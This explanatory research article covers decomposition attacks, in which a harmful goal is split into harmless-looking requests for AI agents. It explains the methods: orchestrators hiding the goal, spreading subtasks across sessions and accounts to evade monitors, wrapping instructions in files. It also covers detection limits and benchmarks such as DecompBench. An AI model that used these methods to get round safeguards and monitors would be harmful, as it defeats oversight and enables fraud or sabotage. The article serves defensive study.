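# Decomposition attacks: splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps for AI agents

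## What a decomposition attack is

In a decomposition attack, someone who expects an AI system to refuse a harmful task splits it into smaller requests that each look harmless, sends them one by one and combines the results. The system may follow its own rules on every request and still supply most of what the person needed. Researchers first described these attacks on chatbots. Later work covers AI agents, which can carry out the steps as well as explain them.

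### Agents and the safeguards around them

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the tool's output joins the conversation for the next step (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). A tool call is an instruction to other software, for instance to run a command, search a mailbox or open a web page. The text the model reads at a given step is its context. A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context, and a new session starts without the earlier text. So an agent that completes the first part of a plan on Monday normally has no trace of it when it receives the second part in a new session on Tuesday.

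Agents usually have two layers of protection against harmful requests. One is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that less capable open-source models often have weaker refusal training, and that users can remove it by training the model a little further. An attacker who can make do with a weaker model can therefore have one that refuses almost nothing.

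The other layer is a monitor, a separate system outside the model that reads an agent's traffic and can flag or block it. The simplest monitors use a guard model, a classifier that checks a prompt or a response against a written policy and labels it safe or unsafe. Some monitors judge only the latest message, and others judge the whole session. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests, sessions or accounts and uses it to judge new ones. Nearly all traffic is harmless, and a company can interrupt or review only a small part of it, so researchers report a monitor's false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations or users that it wrongly flags) alongside the share of attacks that it catches.

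Both layers have trouble with dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. A locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about how door locks fail. Answering it may help the burglar, but refusing would also turn away the locksmith. A decomposition attack exploits this by replacing one plainly harmful request with several dual-use ones.

### The definition

Pramod and colleagues give an exact version. Let *h* be the harmful goal. The attacker splits it into a sequence of requests *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ that meets two conditions:

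*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

The sign ⊨ comes from logic and here means roughly "is enough to accomplish". The requests, called subtasks, accomplish the goal together, but none does so alone. Experimenters compare them with the monolithic task, in which the agent gets the same goal in a single request.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless analogue. Someone with a robotics project asks one question about battery chemistry, another about motor torque and a third about calibrating sensors. The questions share hardly any vocabulary, and people with no interest in robots often ask each of them, but the answers fit together into one design. Here the goal *h* is the robot, which is harmless, but the structure would be the same if *h* were a forbidden goal. This is most of the difficulty, because a safeguard has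 to tell the two cases apart by the purpose of the questions, which may not be apparent from the questions themselves.

The formula doesn't exclude requests that fall short of accomplishing *h* but are still objectionable in themselves, as one stage of a fraud may be. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) adds the requirement that no subtask be a harmful instruction on its own. Most researchers use the term in this sense, but real examples meet the requirement only partly. In many of the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues generated, the agent did something concretely harmful several requests before the one that completed the goal. Whether a subtask looks harmless also depends on the reviewer, since one that passes a guard model may still seem odd to an experienced human.

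Pramod and colleagues have a second formulation that handles this better, because it speaks of probabilities. Write *m*ₜ for the newest message and τₜ₋₁ for everything before it. The attacker wants messages for which

P(*h* | *m*ₜ) ≈ 0 but P(*h* | τₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ) → 1.

A monitor that reads only the message has almost no reason to suspect the goal, but one that has also read the earlier messages can be almost certain of it. On this version, a decomposition is better the less suspicion each piece raises by itself.

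A task can also be split too finely for the attack to be useful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) represents a forbidden text as *w* = *S*({*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}), where each *e* is a permitted fragment and *S* is the structure that joins them. Any text can be split into letters, which no filter could sensibly forbid, but a person who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. The attack is useful only when the attacker knows enough of *S* to request the right fragments but doesn't know what they contain. This limits the attack but doesn't rule out inexpert attackers, because a model may also help with the structure.

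Experiments often report a refusal rate and an attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of tasks on which the agent explicitly declines the task or any of its subtasks. The attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks completed, by the study's stated criterion. The two need not add up to 100 percent, since an agent can accept a task and then fail to complete it.

### Who splits, who answers and who combines

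An attacker has to split the goal into smaller requests, get a model to answer them, and combine the answers. A person can do the first and last steps by hand. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) automates them with a second language model, called the adversarial model, which receives the forbidden question and writes a batch of subquestions. The "victim" model, whose operator filters its inputs and outputs, answers these. The adversarial model then adds the relevant parts of each reply to its notes and uses them to write the next batch. After a fixed number of rounds, it uses the notes to answer the original question, which the victim model never receives.

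A decomposition attack makes sense only if the victim model is more capable than the adversarial model. If the adversarial model could do the whole job, the attacker would have no reason to split it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) base their account of the attacker on this gap in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Their attacker has a weak adversarial model that complies with anything and access to a strong victim model with safeguards. In their terms, "uplift" is what the attacker gains from the strong model beyond what the weak one would give.

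Jones and colleagues observe that many harmful tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. Their attacker gives the malicious part to the weak model, so one of the pieces is openly harmful. The attack still fits the definition from the standpoint of the guarded model's safeguards, because that piece never reaches the guarded model.

When the attack uses an agent, some of the combining happens automatically. A chatbot's answers are only text until someone assembles them. An agent's tool calls change files, databases and accounts, and these changes remain after the session ends, so a later subtask can start from the results of an earlier one. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that a tool acting on a model's outputs might combine permitted pieces into a forbidden result without a knowledgeable user to do it.

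An orchestrator is the person or program that holds the full goal, hands out the subtasks and combines the results. It must hide the goal from the agents that carry out the subtasks, but it need not be the most capable part of the system.

### One conversation, separate sessions, several accounts

In the simplest case, the user sends all the subtasks in one conversation, waiting for the agent to finish each before sending the next. The harmful sequences that Pramod and colleagues turned into agent transcripts contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A monitor that reads the entire session has all the evidence needed to recognise the goal, even if it fails to do so.

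Spreading the steps across separate sessions removes that advantage. This takes no skill. Liao and colleagues mention switching threads, opening a fresh chat or moving to another interface. The quality of the results need not suffer either, provided that each subtask is self-contained. Kothamasu and colleagues write their subtasks so that none depends on the agent remembering an earlier turn. A provider can still connect the sessions if it keeps records and searches them. Some chat products have memory features that carry information from one conversation to another, which suggests that this is technically feasible. It is unclear whether users would accept such surveillance.

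The attacker can also spread the pieces over several accounts or agents. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines a distributed agent attack as one whose subtasks run in separate agent contexts under different user accounts. In the paper's setup, an orchestrator receives the full objective and gives each subordinate agent a narrow description that omits it. The agents' outputs go into a database, and the orchestrator combines them. A standard monitor scores one context at a time, so it receives only the narrow descriptions and the resulting work. Even a monitor that keeps each user's full history has no history for a new account.

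Similarly, in Pramod and colleagues' notation, no single agent's transcript entails *h*, but the union of the transcripts does. They suggest monitoring the orchestrator, because its transcript contains every request it sends. This works if the orchestrator runs on the provider's systems. If an attacker runs it elsewhere, the provider sees only the separate requests. A distributed attack is any decomposition attack whose subtasks run in separate sessions, accounts or agents.

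### How it differs from neighbouring attacks

A jailbreak tries to get a model to comply with a request that is itself harmful, usually by disguising it. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish decomposition attacks from jailbreaks by what counts as success. A jailbreak succeeds only if the attacker obtains one of a set of forbidden outputs. A decomposition attack succeeds to the degree that it brings the attacker closer to the forbidden answer, even if every output is permissible. A model could therefore resist every jailbreak and still be vulnerable to decomposition attacks.

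Some attacks fall between decomposition and jailbreaking. Kothamasu and colleagues use several methods to make subtasks look harmless, including "wrapping", in which one subtask places a harmful instruction inside a neutral-looking file and a later subtask triggers it. This splits the work, but one of the pieces still contains the harmful instruction in disguise, as in a jailbreak. A filter that could recognize the disguised instruction would stop the attack without any information about the other subtasks.

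Gradual escalation is easier to confuse with decomposition because it also proceeds in small steps. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a general question and builds on the model's replies until the model produces something it would have refused at the start. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes the path as moving from background to details to the explicit forbidden request. Russinovich and colleagues stress that the wording can stay innocuous throughout, so the harm may be plainer in the last reply than in the last prompt. Either way, the final exchange contains all of the forbidden content. A decomposition attack has no such exchange, and its steps don't have to share a conversation, as they do in escalation.

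Sequential tool attack chaining is a borderline case. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does damage. These chains resemble escalation because the harmful call comes last, but that call may be dangerous only because of what the earlier ones did, much as throwing away a key is harmless until the other copies are gone. A monitor with access to the state of the environment would recognise the final step as harmful, but one that read only the final request might well miss it.

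In a prompt injection, the user is usually innocent. A third party plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as though the user had given it. In an ordinary decomposition attack, the user is the attacker. This difference affects what a monitor should watch. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that judge the intent behind a conversation's tasks can do well against decomposition but fail badly against injection. Some attacks have features of both, as when an outside agent exchanging messages with the user's agent feeds it a harmful goal in instalments. Pramod and colleagues count this as decomposition, although the goal arrives the way an injection does and the user knows nothing about it.

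### From mosaic prompts to agents

The idea predates language models. Glukhov and colleagues credit the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov with a loophole in his own laws of robotics, in which several robots together poison a human being through acts that each seem innocent to the robot performing them. In a July 2023 paper, they used the term "mosaic prompts" for the language-model version, in which a user asks for permitted fragments in separate contexts and then assembles them. They included this attack in a formal argument about the limits of filtering.

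Experiments followed in June 2024, when Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks among several models. A month later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues introduced the name "Decomposition Attacks" for their automated version. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, so the attack still produced an answer rather than an action.

In 2025, research turned towards detecting these attacks and towards agents that take actions. Brown, Sabbaghi and their co-authors tested defences that track a user over time. In September, Li and colleagues applied decomposition to tool calls, and in November the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had split their work into small tasks for its coding agent, Claude Code. In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and their co-authors presented the first distributed agent attack in the academic literature, noting in a footnote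 that real attackers had already used the method. The following month, Kothamasu and colleagues published DecompBench, a set of agent tasks designed to be split, because harmful tasks written for other tests may not divide cleanly into harmless parts.

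## Why judging one step at a time misses the harm

If honest users send a request as often as attackers do, a filter that sees only that request can't tell which kind of user sent it, and a better classifier won't help. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat this ambiguity as the basis of the attack.

### The argument from missing information

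Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument exact. Take the odds that a user is an attacker rather than an honest person. For a request *q*,

odds after reading *q* = odds before × P(*q* | attacker) / P(*q* | honest).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an attacker is to send *q* than an honest user is. When it equals 1, the odds don't change. The ratio depends on how people behave, so improving the classifier can't change it.

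Because attackers are rare, a single request usually leaves it unlikely that the sender is an attacker, even when attackers are much more likely than honest users to send it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker and that an attacker is five times as likely as an honest user to send each piece of an attack. After one piece, the odds that the sender is an attacker are 5 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.005 percent. In a service with ten million users, 100 would be attackers. If half of them and a tenth of the honest users sent the piece, a filter that blocked it would stop 50 attackers and about a million honest people.

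Now suppose a monitor links seven pieces from the same user. If it treats them as independent, the ratios multiply to 5⁷ = 78,125, and the probability rises to about 44 percent. Five pieces would give only 3 percent, and nine would give 95 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption here because it means that an honest user who sends one piece is no more likely than anyone else to send the others. A person who asks about batteries for a robot will probably ask about motors too. If the pieces also belong to some common honest project, the true figure is lower than 44 percent. Dependence can also help the monitor. An attacker needs all seven pieces, and perhaps very few honest people do, so the combination may indicate an attack even if each piece is equally common among attackers and honest users, but a filter that reads one request at a time cannot detect the combination.

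### How well classifiers do on single prompts

Researchers often measure a classifier's performance by AUC ("area under the curve"). The classifier gives each prompt a score, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so when they are rare, a classifier with a decent AUC may still produce mostly false alarms.

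In 2025, Brown and colleagues used AUC to measure whether the pieces of decomposition attacks are harder to detect than jailbreak prompts. They derived harmful subtasks from questions that leading models refuse, and harmless ones from questions on hazardous subjects that those models answer. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the subtasks, only a little better than guessing, and 0.71 on the jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the examples, its score on the subtasks rose only to 0.76, against 0.89 on the jailbreaks. Even this test favoured the defender, because one model had written all the attacks.

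Part of the initial shortfall came from the classifier rather than from missing information. A theorem from research on AI-written text makes this visible. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the best possible detector, and the mathematics applies to any two sources of text. The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the limit as

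AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. No detector can reach an AUC of 0.7 if the TV is below 0.2, and an AUC of 0.76 requires a TV of at least 0.31. So the harmful and harmless subtasks did differ, and the untrained guard model missed much of the difference.

But that difference may have little to do with intent, because the labels record which set of questions a subtask came from, and the two sets may differ in topic or difficulty. An AUC of 0.76 would also be too low for a working filter. Brown and colleagues also set a classifier that judges prompts one at a time to catch 90 percent of the harmful ones. When 1 prompt in 100 was harmful, only 1.5 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Bayes' rule implies that it flagged more than half of the harmless prompts, and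 that a flag multiplied the odds that a prompt was harmful by only about 1.5.

Sun and colleagues show how easily a classifier can seem to detect attacks when it is only picking up an incidental difference between data sets. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when given the whole task, and split each into requests for separate functions. For every function, they generated requests from innocent settings and kept only those whose answers passed the same tests. IBM's guard model Granite Guardian separated 81 attack requests from 2,491 of these matched requests with an AUC of 0.66, and a simple classifier based on words and characters was almost perfect. But every matched request contained the same 162 characters of boilerplate, which the attack requests lacked. Without it, Granite Guardian's AUC fell to 0.50 and the simple classifier's to 0.49, about the same as guessing at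 random.

In another test with strict limits on false alarms, Granite Guardian blocked about 0.5 percent of ordinary, unrelated requests and stopped none of the attacks. The experiment with matched requests builds in the premise of the missing-information argument, that honest users want the same things as attackers. It therefore shows what happens when the premise is true, but not how often it is true in real traffic.

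For agent tasks, the closest evidence comes from Kothamasu and colleagues, who ran three guard models on all the subtasks in their 253 tasks, without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guard models labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 percent of the subtasks harmless. This doesn't establish that honest users send such subtasks as often as attackers do. Few honest people may make a particular request even though it breaks no rule, and the request is then some evidence that the sender is an attacker.

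### Why no filter on meaning is complete

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that a provider that stops guessing at intent and instead filters text by its meaning still cannot guarantee that forbidden content never gets out. For computer programs, they rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is forbidden. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

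Their other proof covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies, such as a cipher, and that the filter has no record of which transformations the user can undo. Any permitted output might then be a forbidden text in coded form. If the filter must reject the coded form of everything it rejects in plain form, it has to reject all texts or none.

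The assumption that models can follow such instructions has become more realistic. Models in 2023 often made mistakes on them, but an agent that can run code should make far fewer. The standard for the filter is easier to dispute. The filter must reject any text that could be an encoded one, however unlikely that is, whereas a real provider might tolerate rare failures. A filter that also reads the user's request could look for the instructions to encode text, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that combine inputs and outputs.

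Decomposition avoids these objections because it needs no encoding. Each fragment is permissible in plain text, and information about how the fragments fit together never passes through the filter. An adversary can therefore work out the forbidden answer from permitted ones even if the filter applies its own standard correctly every time.

Glukhov and colleagues consider a possible defense in which the provider allows only pre-approved prompts and outputs and checks every combination of them. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and the checking could be infeasible. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. However, their argument is about guarantees, and they would assess the attack's practical danger case by case.

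### How much leaks, and what it costs to stop it

A year later, Glukhov and colleagues moved from asking whether an output is forbidden to measuring how much it helps an attacker. They compare the problem to database privacy, where removing names doesn't make people anonymous because a combination of ordinary details may still identify someone.

Let *p*₀ be the adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before it consults the model, and *p*₁ its confidence afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

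IIL = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ separates them: with natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

They applied the measure to 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flags as unsafe. Small models attacked a much larger model protected by filters, using six subquestions per attack. With Mistral 7B as the adversary, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a model keeps rewriting its prompt. The gap in chemistry was smaller and could have been due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B extracted less than Mistral, 0.59 in biology, but its decomposition attacks there triggered only about three flags per hundred.

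Brown and colleagues object that WMDP, the set these questions come from, is a poor stand-in for misuse. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answer more than 99.9 percent of its questions without refusing, and splitting a question makes the results worse when a model is willing to answer it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how weak the filters are than about access to dangerous knowledge.

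A provider has to withhold some answers to limit leakage, and Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound on how much can leak over many exchanges. If a filter keeps the expected leakage from each exchange to at most ε, the total over *k* exchanges is at most *k*ε plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given the attacker's target. So the more questions an attacker can ask, the smaller ε has to be to limit the total, and the more the provider has to withhold.

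One example of such a filter passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. It sets *t* to ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question, up to a maximum of 1. Honest users then get a fraction *t* of the usefulness they would have had without the filter. Suppose the most revealing question leaks 2 units and the provider wants to limit total leakage over ten exchanges to 0.2 units. Ignoring dependence between exchanges, each may leak 0.02 units, so the filter can pass on only one answer in a hundred.

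No company would run such a service, and the mechanism is deliberately crude, since it treats every question as if it might be the most revealing. A more general theorem covers any filter that keeps leakage per exchange below ε. Under such a filter, an honest user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts. The first is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain even for someone who knew the adversary's answer. The second is how much the reply increases an adversary's confidence in permissible answers. A locksmith whose question overlaps with a burglar's will therefore lose a good deal of information, while someone who wants a cake recipe may lose none.

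This trade-off depends on demanding assumptions. The provider must know the worst-case leakage for every belief an adversary might start with, which nobody can calculate for a real model. The bound for repeated exchanges also assumes that the filter cannot take earlier exchanges into account. A provider that links a user's sessions can do better by withholding an answer only when it would complete a harmful task. The measure also treats harm as the attacker's confidence in an answer, which suits chatbots better than agents, because an agent can do harm by deleting someone's files even if the attacker learns nothing.

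### Good answers make good pieces

Improving a model can also affect what an attacker is able to assemble, even if every answer remains permissible. Liao and colleagues prove a theorem about this. An attacker sends *k* permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers by a fixed procedure. The composed risk *R* is the probability that the result is forbidden. The reference risk *R*\* is the same probability when the answers come from the distribution that training approximates, which a perfect learner with unlimited data would reproduce. The excess loss Δ is the amount by which the model's average prediction error on permitted questions exceeds that of the perfect learner. Then

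|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

The proof starts with excess loss, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The divergences of *k* independent answers add up to *k*Δ. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, because processing data never makes two sources easier to tell apart. By Pinsker's inequality, the total limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions, including the event that the combined result is forbidden.

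None of these steps depends on whether any single answer is harmful. So when a developer brings the model closer to the reference distribution on permitted questions, this also reduces how much the risk from combining its answers can differ from the risk already latent in the data.

The guarantee is weak unless the excess loss is tiny. With *k* = 5 and a reference risk of 0.30, the theorem guarantees a composed risk of at least about 0.08 if the excess loss is 0.02, and about 0.23 if it is 0.002. Above an excess loss of roughly 0.036, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The loss is measured over the whole answer, so for an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), 0.02 means an excess of 0.0001 per token. Real models are probably not that close to perfect, so the theorem is more useful for explaining a mechanism than for calculating a model's risk.

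The proof also doesn't show that risk must rise with scale. The limit applies in both directions, so a model whose composed risk is above the reference could become safer as its excess loss falls. If the data lack the ingredients for a harmful result, the reference risk may be close to zero, and a better model will approach that. The proof assumes the questions are fixed before the answers arrive, so it doesn't cover an attacker who bases each question on the previous answer.

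Liao and colleagues tested the underlying idea by breaking 100 how-to instructions into separate facts and training models on a corpus that included the facts but not the instructions. Wider models assigned the withheld instructions a higher probability, which suggests that they were better at piecing the instructions together from scattered facts. However, the models had only three layers and the instructions were ordinary WikiHow entries, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism without measuring how dangerous it is.

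### Pieces that carry traces of the goal

The missing-information argument assumes that honest users would send each piece just as often as attackers would. The main reply is that attackers rarely manage to write such pieces. Models fail to answer many of the pieces attackers do write. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of the subtasks. Better disguise helps the attacker, but it may not get every piece fully answered. When Liao and colleagues had a model rewrite their subquestions in neutral, scholarly language, GPT-5.2 still refused 1.8 percent outright and 19.2 percent in part.

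*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that weak evidence can accumulate in the problem Sadasivan and colleagues studied, detecting AI-generated text. If two sources differ at all, a detector with enough independent samples can tell them apart, because the total variation distance between the two sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The same reasoning supports monitors that combine weak signals from many requests.

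An attack may not contain enough pieces for this to work. With the likelihood ratio of 5 in the earlier illustration, seven pieces brought the probability to 44 percent. With a ratio of 1.5, roughly that of a flag from Brown and colleagues' single-prompt classifier, seven flagged pieces would bring it to less than 0.02 percent, and reaching even odds would take nearly thirty. A stricter threshold should make each flag stronger evidence, but the classifier would then miss more of the pieces.

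The monitor must also identify which requests belong together, and the requests themselves can help with this. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find requests that serve the same goal. For each of 2,005 subtasks, they used it to search for companion subtasks among 50,000 real chatbot queries. The top result was a companion 95.7 percent of the time. This fell to 77.2 percent when they added, for each subtask, five similar-sounding requests with other purposes.

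## How testers build a decomposition test for an agent

To measure how well decomposition attacks work on agents, researchers need harmful tasks that an agent would refuse when given whole, pieces of those tasks that it might accept, and a way to tell whether the pieces produced the original harm. Kothamasu and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they built such a test, DecompBench, which they revised in October 2026. Most of the difficulties they faced also arise in other tests.

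### The tasks in DecompBench

A DecompBench task has to meet four criteria. It must be clearly harmful as a whole, because otherwise the agent has no reason to refuse it. It must require several steps, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. Each step must be harmless on its own. Finally, a weak model without safeguards must be unable to complete the task, because otherwise the attack would offer no uplift.

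These criteria select for goals whose steps are harmful only in combination. Many harmful goals probably contain a step that nobody could make look innocent, and DecompBench leaves those goals out. Its results therefore can't show what share of harmful goals an attacker could split successfully.

The tasks take place in a simulated workplace with a database, a file store, a code-hosting site and similar services. Kothamasu and colleagues first listed 335 capabilities, or single operations an agent can perform there, such as listing a directory or reading a table. They described each capability in neutral terms and tagged it with one or more of ten roles it could play in a larger plan, such as finding something or changing a file.

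They then wrote 101 task templates by hand, each a dependency graph. Each point in the graph is an abstract step, and an arrow joins two steps when one needs the other's output. A harmless graph for setting up office birthday reminders might have three steps: finding the staff list, looking up each person's birthday, and writing the dates into a calendar. The role tags determine which capabilities can fill each point, so one template can produce many concrete graphs, depending for example on whether the staff list is in a database or a spreadsheet. The arrows also make the task easy to divide, since they show what each step has to pass to the next.

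Mechanically filling in templates produces some nonsense, so a language model scored each concrete graph from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for realism. The researchers rejected any graph that scored below 3 on either. Another model turned the remaining graphs into written tasks. The final set has 253 tasks in eight categories of harm, and almost half are in two categories, audit tampering and financial crime. A language model then rewrote each task as a series of three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six, that were meant to look harmless.

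To check the third criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues ran three guard models on all 1,522 subtasks, and each labelled about 97 percent of them harmless. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because guard models are poor at recognising the pieces of an attack and might have passed many subtasks that a careful reader would question. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the guard models on 95 to 99 percent of them, which implies that this person also found nearly all of them harmless. A second annotator would have made the check more convincing.

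The remaining 3 percent could also matter more than it seems. It amounts to 41 to 53 flagged subtasks, depending on the guard model. If each were in a different task, they would affect up to about a fifth of the 253 tasks.

### Running each task whole and in pieces

Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven models in OpenHands, an open-source program that runs a language model as an agent. They gave each agent every task both as a single prompt (the monolithic condition) and as a series of subtasks, clearing the conversation history after each subtask.

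The testers restored the environment to its original state before each new task but not between subtasks, so the agent's changes to files and databases were the only connection between subtasks. This setup imitates an attacker who uses a new account for each subtask but points every agent at the same computers.

Such tests are slow because the tasks share services and would interfere with one another if run at the same time. Running the full set on one model took about 15 hours with whole tasks and 36 hours with subtasks. Kothamasu and colleagues ran the three smaller models three times each but the four larger ones only once, so they couldn't directly measure how much the larger models' results vary between runs.

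As a control, they gave the whole tasks to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It refused none of the 253 tasks and completed none, which supports the fourth criterion. But they didn't test it on the subtasks. If it could complete those one at a time, an attacker who had the list of subtasks wouldn't need a stronger agent. Llama 3.1 8B was also released in 2024, and attackers can now choose among much stronger open models.

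The comparison is also weakened because the two conditions differ in more than the splitting. The instructions for generating the whole tasks required a verb that names the harmful act and ruled out any backstory, so these tasks are blunter than real attackers rarely need to be. They also describe only the end state, leaving the agent to work out how to reach it, while the subtasks amount to a plan. An agent might therefore refuse the subtasks less often partly because their wording is milder, and complete them more often partly because the planning is already done. Giving the agent all the subtasks in a single prompt would help separate these effects from the effect of splitting.

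### Scoring the results

Each task has about four checkpoints, which are yes-or-no conditions that a successful attack must satisfy. In the birthday example, one checkpoint might be that the calendar contains an entry for every employee. This can be checked with a simple rule applied to the environment after the attack. Other conditions, such as whether a document looks convincing, need judgement, so GPT-4o grades them.

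Suppose, for illustration, that testers give an agent ten tasks in pieces and that each task has four checkpoints.

| Outcome | Tasks | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Attempted but not completed | 3 | 6 of 12 |
| Refused at one of the subtasks | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 10 | 31 of 40 |

The refusal rate is 1 in 10, or 10 percent, because declining any one subtask counts as refusing the task. The attack success rate is 60 percent, because only a task that passes all its checkpoints counts as a success. The checkpoint pass rate is 31 out of 40, or 77.5 percent.

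Kothamasu and colleagues also report what share of the failed tasks involved a refusal. Here the agent failed four tasks and refused one of them, so the share is 25 percent. The other three count as capability failures, meaning the agent tried and didn't succeed. A low success rate is less reassuring when it comes from capability failures, because an agent that mistypes commands may succeed after the next upgrade, while one that refuses will probably keep refusing.

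The refused task in the example still passed one checkpoint. The agent had changed something before it refused, and refusing did not undo the change. In some attacks the early steps do little harm without the later ones, but in others they do more, and an attacker could also take the partial result to another model.

### Converting tasks from older tests

Writing new tasks is laborious, so some researchers start from existing ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) assembled 365 harmful tasks for MT-AgentRisk, a test described in *Unsafer in Many Turns*. They took 350 from earlier collections and made the other 15 by altering harmless tasks. The tasks involve files, databases, the command line, a web browser and the note-taking service Notion. A language model converted each task into a conversation of two to seven user requests, 3.2 on average. The researchers read every conversion and had the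 model redo those that had lost the harmful purpose or made no sense.

Only 30.4 percent of the conversions are decompositions, in which the harm emerges when the subtasks are combined. The other 69.6 percent use a format that Li and colleagues call "addition", which keeps the harmful task intact but has the agent reach it through an extra layer of indirection. This is similar to asking someone who won't read an insult aloud to open an envelope and read out whatever is inside.

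So a success rate for the whole of MT-AgentRisk mostly measures something other than decomposition. Later users can easily miss this. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, describes the test as splitting harmful tasks into individually permissible requests. Li and colleagues do report the two formats separately, and the two had similar success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.5. DecompBench partly shares this problem because of its "wrapped" subtasks.

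Older tasks may also fail the first and last of DecompBench's criteria. When Kothamasu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the MT-AgentRisk tasks without splitting them, it refused 55 percent and completed nearly a third. It refused 90 percent of the unsplit tasks in DecompBench. Including tasks that an agent will do whole raises the success rate for both split and unsplit tasks.

Because all the requests in MT-AgentRisk share one conversation, its length might also affect the agent. Li and colleagues tested this on 70 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They lengthened some conversations by splitting the harmful task further and others by inserting simple, unrelated requests between the original ones. Attacks succeeded more often in both cases, but the increase was larger with further splitting. Part of the apparent effect of decomposition within a single conversation may therefore come from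 length or distraction. DecompBench avoids this by clearing the history.

### Checking that the harm needs every piece

A guard model's classification of a subtask as harmless is indirect evidence. Sometimes testers can instead carry out part of the attack and check whether it has already done damage. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) does this for coding agents. The attacker files three routine-looking requests for changes to a web application, which together leave it with a security flaw. For each of 199 such chains, a program tries to exploit the application after each change. It must fail after the first and second changes and succeed after the third.

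This comes close to the formal definition of a decomposition attack, and it also rules out chains whose last request is unnecessary. But many candidates fail. Steinberg and Gal kept about half of roughly 400. They most often rejected a chain because its exploit worked only intermittently, and about a quarter of the rejected chains divided the work at points where no engineer would.

The exploit program doesn't show whether the requests look innocent. To test this, Steinberg and Gal asked five people with professional coding experience to read the 21 chains that had best escaped automated code review and flag any request that seemed suspicious. The chains met the researchers' preset threshold, which allowed at most one of the five readers to object to a chain. These were the stealthiest chains, so the result may not hold for the other 178.

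Steinberg and Gal also tried to make the monolithic condition fairer. Their single prompt describes the full change in technical terms, as an ordinary engineering request, and doesn't name the flaw. Yet in some of the refusals they print, the agents describe the request as an explicit demand for a vulnerability. Either the prompts revealed the purpose more than the researchers intended, or the agents inferred it. How much of the effect to attribute to splitting depends on which explanation is right.

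### Decompositions written by experts

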